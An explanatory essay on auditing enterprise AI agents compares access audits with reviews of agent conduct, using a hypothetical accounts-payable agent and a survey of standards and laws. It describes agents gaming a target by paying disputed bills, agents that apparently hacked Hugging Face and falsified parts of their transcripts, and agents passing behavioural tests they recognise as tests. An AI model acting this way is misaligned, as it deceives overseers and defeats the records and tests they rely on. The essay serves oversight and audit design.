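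A payment test can catch some of an agent's misconduct if the auditor compares the payment with something other than the agent's permissions. An auditor who compares each payment with the original invoice would notice that the agent had paid $9,400 on a bill for $940.0. An auditor who also asked for the company's record of disputes could recognize the disputed bill.

### Testing every payment

Software can remove the sampling problem by testing all the payments, and it can do so every day. Auditors already work this way in some areas. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes auditors using software to study how different types of transactions relate, compare a company's figures with outside information, or repeat its calculations. The PCAOB has updated its standards to cover such analysis, with an emphasis on checking that the electronic data is reliable. The new standards apply to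 audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to the Federal Register.

Suppose the company writes a test that compares each payment with its orders, disputes and due dates. The test catches all 12 bad payments but also wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

*payments to investigate* = 12 + (1% × 5,988) ≈ 72

One in six of the flagged payments is bad. A random sample of 60 takes almost as much work to read and contains 0.12 bad payments on average. Even if the test caught only half of the bad payments, reading the flagged ones would be a far better use of the reader's time.

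Testing every payment can also reveal patterns that no single payment shows. If the company pays Acme's bills two days after they arrive but pays other suppliers after 28 days, comparing the averages will show the difference. There may be an innocent reason, such as a discount for early payment, but the company will know to look for one.

Like the purchase order check, these tests catch only what someone has thought to look for. Company data can also be too poor for the software to use, which is one reason the British regulator expects sampling to remain common. Even the firms that were moving away from sampling individual transactions expected to keep sampling when they test controls.

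### Reviewing conduct

To judge whether the agent behaved as the company wanted, an investigator has to collect evidence that an access review doesn't need.

| Reviewing access to the payment system | Reviewing conduct in paying the $9,400 bill |
|---|---|
| Did the account have permission to pay? | Did the company want to pay this bill now? |
| Who approved the permission? | Had the agent read that the bill was in dispute? |
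| Was the amount under the limit? | What alternatives did the agent have, and why did it reject them? |
| Does the agent still need the account? | Did the agent tell its manager truthfully what it had done? |
| Is the access the same as last quarter? | Does the agent treat other suppliers' disputed bills the same way? |

An auditor can answer the questions on the left from the permission system and the payment log. To answer the questions on the right, the auditor also needs the agent's instructions, the messages it read, the reasoning it wrote down, and its reports to people. A manager would ask an employee who settled a disputed bill much the same questions, but with an agent the company may be able to read what it wrote while deciding.

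Permission rules can miss misconduct made up of individually acceptable steps. Security Today gives the example of an agent that summarizes patients' records for clinicians. It has permission to use the clinical, laboratory and billing systems, and it routinely combines their data, which the hospital normally governs separately. The access system allows each request, and only someone who looks at the whole sequence will see the problem. Roy Katmor, who runs an identity software company, suggests in Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026) that companies record each agent's approved purpose and compare it with what the agent does. A reviewer can then check the sequence against that purpose, though one as broad as "pay suppliers" would leave many cases unclear.

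After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the agents did in its systems, but not of why they did it. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive asked OpenAI for the agents' traces. Executives at other AI companies also wanted information that an access log could not have provided. One of the questions in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was how the model had rationalized its behavior.

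The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows what a review of conduct involves. They worked from seven agreed questions, including what the agents did and in what order, how the agents collaborated, and why they joined the attack. The investigators had the agents' transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Their first set of transcripts was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set, which still lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

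Wijk and colleagues estimate that their work used about $400,000 of AI processing, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of that went on experiments. They say the AI agents that did much of the reading were often unreliable. An invoice agent's transcripts should be much shorter and cheaper to read, but having people read all 6,000 each quarter would probably still cost too much. The company could instead have people read the transcripts behind the 72 flagged payments, plus a few chosen at random in case its tests check for the wrong things.

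Even with good evidence, reviewers may disagree about an agent's motives, as OpenAI did with Wijk and colleagues. But a company doesn't always need to settle that question. It can establish that the agent had read about the dispute and paid anyway, which is enough to justify changing the agent's instructions or replacing the model.

OpenAI now watches its agents' reasoning, tool use and actions more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists alignment auditing, which tests a model's behavior, separately from network and access protections. Automated monitoring of agents is imperfect, so people still need to examine some of the records.

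In a survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) and commissioned by the vendor Strata Identity, 84% of organizations doubted that they could pass an audit of agent behavior or access controls. The survey combined the two, so the result doesn't show which worried them more.

### Records that the agent cannot change

An investigator can only review conduct that someone recorded, which is the best argument for the logging that access audits already encourage. If a company keeps complete logs under a separate identity for each agent, it can later reconstruct what each one read, did and reported, even if nobody suspected anything at the time. It can't do this if it logs all its agents under a shared account and deletes the logs after a month.

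The agent must not be able to edit its own record. In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. A company can reduce this risk by having a separate system write the log under an account the agent can't use. South similarly recommends giving autonomous agents their own audit trails, credentials and permissions.

Another protection is to link the entries so that changes become visible. For each entry, the logging system calculates a fingerprint, a short code that depends on the entry's contents and on the fingerprint before it:

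*fingerprint of entry k* = *hash*(entry *k*, fingerprint of entry *k* − 1)

If someone later changes entry 500, its fingerprint and all the ones after it will no longer match. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

Linking the entries protects what is in the log but can't reveal an action that the system never recorded. Auditors have the same problem with company accounts, so they start from a different source. For payments, the company can compare its log with the bank's statements, which the agent can't edit. It has no comparable record of the explanations the agent gives its manager unless it keeps the messages.

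## What current standards and laws ask about AI agents

The standards a company has adopted and the laws that apply to it determine whether it has to keep its agent's messages or test how the agent behaves. As of December 2026, US government guidance on companies' agents mostly concerns identity and access. A new certificate and parts of the European Union's AI law go further by calling for tests of the AI system itself. But the certificate's tests tend to focus on resistance to attackers, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

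### The same-permissions test

Suppose the company is choosing between two models for its accounts-payable agent, and either would run under the same account, permissions and approvals. One pays the bills the company wants paid, while the other also pays disputed bills to reduce late payments. A standard or law helps the company tell the models apart only if it calls for evidence that would differ between them.

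How much a pass is worth depends on how often each kind of agent would get one:

*odds of misalignment after a pass* = *odds before* × *chance a misaligned agent passes* ÷ *chance a well-behaved agent passes*

Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its agent is misaligned. With some invented pass rates, the formula gives these results:

| Check | Misaligned agent passes | Well-behaved agent passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
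|---|---|---|---|
| Access audit | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Test of behavior | 30% | 95% | 3.4% |
| Test of behavior that the agent usually recognizes as a test | 90% | 95% | 9.5% |

The access audit gives the company no new evidence about whether its agents are misaligned. A behavioral test can provide much more, but it loses most of its value if misaligned agents behave well whenever they suspect they are being tested.

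A control that fails the same-permissions test can still be useful. For example, the purchase order check limits what either agent can spend. Record-keeping requirements are a mixed case because the two agents would leave different records, but the company would comply with either agent unless someone also has to judge what the records show.

### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February 2026 by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would cover how to identify agents, authorize them, link them to the people they act for, log their actions, and track the data they use.

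The paper contains questions for the public and no requirements. Most of the questions are about access, such as how to manage agents' keys. One is about the basic difficulty of establishing least privilege when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Two other questions come closer to addressing misalignment. NIST asked "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" and how to ensure that agents log their intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. Tamper-proofing would show that nobody had altered the agent's statement, but not that the statement was true. The evidence from the two accounts-payable agents would be more likely to differ if the log also included the reasoning each one wrote while deciding.

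The paper has a heading for hijacking by planted instructions, with questions about how to prevent it and limit the damage. No heading covers an agent that goes wrong without an attacker, though respondents could raise this under a general question about what risks worried them. The project would start with agents inside a company, where the company has more control, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. At first, then, it would not cover the situation Hugging Face faced when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

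NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI. According to the page, the center is still soliciting comments and has published a summary of the responses, but has not yet released a draft project description. The center eventually intends to write a practice guide with worked examples, but the project does not yet include anything an auditor could test a company against.

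#### The August article

NIST's August 2026 article, *Back to the Future*, warns organizations against sharing people's credentials with agents, giving agents long-lived keys or broad access, running agents under users' local accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. It suggests that evaluating their identity practices against current standards is one of the most important things organizations can do.

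A company could follow nearly all of this advice and still be unable to tell the two accounts-payable agents apart, because each can have its own identity, a short-lived token and narrow permissions.

The advice on human approval is a partial exception. Fisher and Galluzzo compare frequent approval requests to an attack in which a thief floods a user with login prompts until the user accepts one. One remedy they point to is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. If the accounts-payable agent had to list the bills it planned to pay, the misaligned agent's list would include the disputed one, and a manager who knew about the dispute could strike it out. The manager would need to read the list carefully, but one list a week is easier to read than 500 separate requests.

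#### Control overlays

NIST is also adapting its catalog of security controls to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. Two of the proposed overlays cover agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together. The overlays focus on "protecting the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of information and users".

Those three aims are the traditional goals of information security, and a misaligned agent can violate any of them. An agent that deletes a database harms availability, and one that leaks blueprints harms confidentiality. An agent that pays a disputed bill is harder to classify, because it reveals no secret, breaks no system, and creates an accurate payment record.

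The catalog already contains controls written for insiders, such as separation of duties and dual approval, so the agent overlays could include them. These controls would limit the damage either accounts-payable agent could do, but evidence that the company had implemented them would be the same for both agents. The discussion draft that NIST (2026) released in January covers predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), not agents.

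### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Current SOC 2 criteria and ISO 27001 controls apply to agents mainly because agents have accounts. An auditor would check the same approvals under CC6.3 whichever model the company chose.

ISO 27001's control 8.16 requires companies to monitor networks, systems and applications for "anomalous behaviour", which could help detect a misaligned agent. An agent that suddenly started paying disputed bills might stand out. But if it had paid them since its first day, the monitoring software would have learned to treat those payments as normal, and would be more likely to flag the change if the company replaced the agent with a well-behaved one.

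SOC 2's optional processing integrity category fits better. Paying disputed bills doesn't meet the company's objectives, so evidence under this category could differ between the two agents. A customer who relies on another firm's agent could reasonably ask for a SOC 2 report that covers this category.

The AICPA is now revising the criteria. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft has new points of focus on how companies govern AI, monitor their models, look after training data and tell people when AI produced an output. Others cover prompt manipulation and data poisoning, which are attacks, and the risks of automated decisions. The points on model monitoring and automated decisions could also cover misalignment, depending on what the company chooses to monitor. Comparing payments with the company's record of disputes would reveal a difference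 between the two models, but tracking how quickly the agent responds would not.

Points of focus are optional in the current criteria. If they remain optional in the new edition, a company could get a clean report without addressing each of them. The AICPA is accepting comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier.

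### Certificates and lists made for AI

#### AIUC-1

The AICPA is also promoting a certificate that involves testing the agent. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in October 2026. The joint offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, AIUC's own certificate for AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a promising step and notes that it includes retesting every quarter. She runs Schellman, which sells assessments of AI systems.

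According to Sensiba, an audit firm that offers the service, certifying an agent under AIUC-1 requires an accredited auditor to review its production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. This covers more than an access audit because some of the evidence comes from the agent's behavior, so two agents with identical permissions could get different results.

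They might not differ on the disputed bill, though. An adversarial prompt is meant to push the agent into doing something wrong, so it mainly tests resistance to hijacking and abuse. The misaligned accounts-payable agent could refuse every fraudulent request and still pay the disputed bill without any such prompt, because a late payment would count against it. To expose that tendency, a tester would have to give the agent ordinary work in which the easiest way to meet its target is one the company would reject.

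Even thousands of clean results leave some room for doubt. If an agent gets through 3,000 prompts without a failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of such prompts:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

At 2,000 payments a month, a 0.1% failure rate would mean two bad payments. That calculation assumes the agent fails on invoices no more often than on the test prompts, which the tester can't know without testing invoices.

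AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor seeking certification decides which of its products count as agents and which to submit. The vendor also chooses the auditor from firms that AIUC accredits. A buyer should check that the certified agent has the same tools and instructions as the one it is buying, since either can change how the agent behaves.

#### ISO 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI within an organization. As with ISO 27001, an outside body can certify that an organization meets it. The standard's controls include defining and documenting how the organization verifies and validates an AI system, monitoring the system in operation, and making sure people use it as intended.

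These controls cover a system's performance more than ISO 27001 does, but the organization sets its own criteria. The two agents would produce different results if the company's validation plan included a batch of disputed bills, but both could score 99% if the plan measured only how accurately they read invoices. The certifier examines whether the company has a sound process and follows it, so a certificate alone doesn't show which plan the company used.

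#### HITRUST and OWASP

HITRUST introduced a separate AI security certificate in late 2024. It adds requirements for AI systems to an ordinary HITRUST assessment, mostly to address threats to those systems, such as poisoned data and planted instructions. An agent protected against both could still pay the disputed bill, so most of the evidence would be the same whether or not the model would pay it.

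OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of the top ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. Goal hijacking is first, and the abuse of identities and privileges is third. The tenth is "rogue agents", which covers agents that depart from their intended function. This is the closest any of these security documents comes to naming misalignment as a separate risk. But the list is advice, so a company can't cite it as proof that anyone has checked its agents.

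### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring, judging people's creditworthiness and operating critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the accounts-payable agent would normally fall outside these duties, even though it can move $20 million a month.

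An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall within them. Suppose two such agents have permission to read applications and submit a ranking, and one marks down people with career breaks even though the employer told it not to.

| Duty | Operative words | Would the evidence differ between the two agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | "automatic recording of events (logs)" | The logs might, but either agent meets the duty if the system can record the required events |
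| Human oversight (Article 14) | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | Little, if the evidence is about the system's design; more, if it includes what overseers found |
| Robustness (Article 15) | "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Yes, if the accuracy measure reflects the employer's instruction |

The oversight duty requires more than an approval button, because the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected performance and stop the system. The Act also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An overseer who compared the rankings of similar applicants with and without career breaks would notice the difference, but probably wouldn't if they reviewed each ranking separately, just as a single payment doesn't reveal favoritism toward Acme.

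A separate duty to manage risk does best on the same-permissions test because it requires evidence of how a system performs, regardless of who has access to it. Companies that supply high-risk systems must test them against metrics and thresholds that are set in advance and suit the system's purpose. But the suppliers set these metrics and thresholds themselves, and for most of the listed uses they also assess their own compliance without an outside examiner.

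The logging duty helps later investigators. Suppliers and users generally must keep the logs they control for at least six months, long enough to compare an agent's decisions over several months.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amendment adopted in 2026 moved their start to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring systems. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is August 2, 2028.

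### The White House Accord

The United States has taken a voluntary approach with the largest developers. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, suggests that the accord is not legally binding.

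The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

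The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls. That needn't be a problem, since an auditor can point out where a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the standard would later be examining its own work.

Little is known about what the auditors will examine. According to Desai, the accord calls for them to assess whether the developers' internal controls work. "Technical safety controls" could mean limits on who can reach a model, tests of how the model behaves, or both. A developer that interpreted the term as access limits alone could produce the same evidence for a well-behaved model and a misaligned one. The commitment to monitor "model safety" suggests that the White House intends more than access checks, but it applies to the internal team rather than the auditor.

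Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She adds that the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to test internal controls. A developer that hired only an accounting firm might get a careful opinion on its procedures but learn little about its model.

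Another auditor made a similar request for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects the public and stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in strict entry requirements. Still, the concern about undercutting is reasonable given the allegations against Delve, which reportedly cut its SOC 2 price by more than half during a negotiation.

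The accord applies to companies that develop AI and hardware for it. A manufacturer that buys a model to pay its suppliers has made no commitment under it. The manufacturer could benefit if developers published what their auditors found about a model's behavior, but it would still have to find out how the model acts with the manufacturer's own instructions and invoices.

### What companies do in practice

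The available surveys cover agents' identities more than their behavior. In the March 2026 survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance, 36% of organizations gave agents their own identity, so about 64% apparently did not. A manager reviewing access at those organizations would see the permissions of an employee or a shared account, but no separate entry for the agent that the manager could confirm or remove. So probably well below half of organizations properly review their agents' permissions.

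It is much less clear how many companies test their agents' conduct, because the survey that Strata Identity commissioned did not separate agent behavior from access controls. An independent survey could settle this by asking companies whether, before giving an agent permission to act, they tested it on cases where the quickest solution was one they would not want.

Many companies have not yet done the basic identity work that an IAM audit would examine, so on the available evidence it would be an exaggeration to say that governance of companies' agents depends on such audits. Existing standards have detailed requirements and established test procedures for access, but their requirements about behavior tend to leave the measure of success to the company.

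### Should identity come first?

Many security specialists want companies to start with agent identity. NIST expects solutions to agents' new problems to build on practices that identity specialists have refined for years, and it notes that standards for short-lived, narrowly limited credentials already exist. Guardrails built into models, by contrast, are "not yet fully equipped" for the security problems agents bring. CISA and its partners also recommend giving every agent its own identity with narrow privileges, according to Enterprise Security Tech. In the same article, a commentator named Surace says every agent should have a human owner who approves what it can do and what risks it may take.

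This order makes practical sense. A company that can't tell which agent made a payment can't investigate that agent or shut it off without stopping others. The methods are also well understood. An administrator can confirm that a token expires after 15 minutes, but there is not yet an equally reliable way to confirm that a model has no unwanted tendencies.

Critics reply that a company may stop there. In its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), submitted to NIST, The Box Commons argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence of how safely it behaves. The organization proposes requiring agents to have a behavioral safety certificate, linked to insurance, before they can act in sensitive settings. Several readers made related points under NIST's article. One wrote, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."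 Another observed that a company can know every identity and have only valid authorizations, yet still lose track of whether the agent is doing what the company originally approved. Some of the commenters were promoting their own products, but their point doesn't depend on those products.

The Box Commons' proposal is easier to carry out than it may sound, because an authorization function can check a test result even though it can't check an agent's motive. A rule could allow payments only from an agent whose current model and instructions passed a behavior test in the last 90 days. The result would be the same for all 2,000 payments a month, so the rule would block agents that failed the test but wouldn't catch bad payments from an agent that passed. The rule would also depend on the quality of the test, since a model that recognized the test could pass it and misbehave afterward.

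The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The Box Commons proposes checking agents' behavior as well as their identity, and its certificate would be useless without a reliable way to tell which agent had earned it. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that agents may exceed even strict permissions. Their main disagreement is about what a company may conclude once the identity work is done. The critics' worry about false assurance has some support from Equifax, where subsidiaries relied on an ISO 27001 certificate and neglected their own security reviews. A manager could make the same mistake with an agent that has a clean access audit.

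Identity should come first, because a test result has to be attached to a particular agent, but that is a poor reason to postpone the tests. Before the accounts-payable agent gets permission to pay, the company could run it on last year's invoices, including 20 bills that were in dispute. An agent that would pay half of such bills has about a one-in-a-million chance of paying none of the 20. An agent that would pay 5% of them has a 36% chance, so the company would still need its payment limits after the agent passed.
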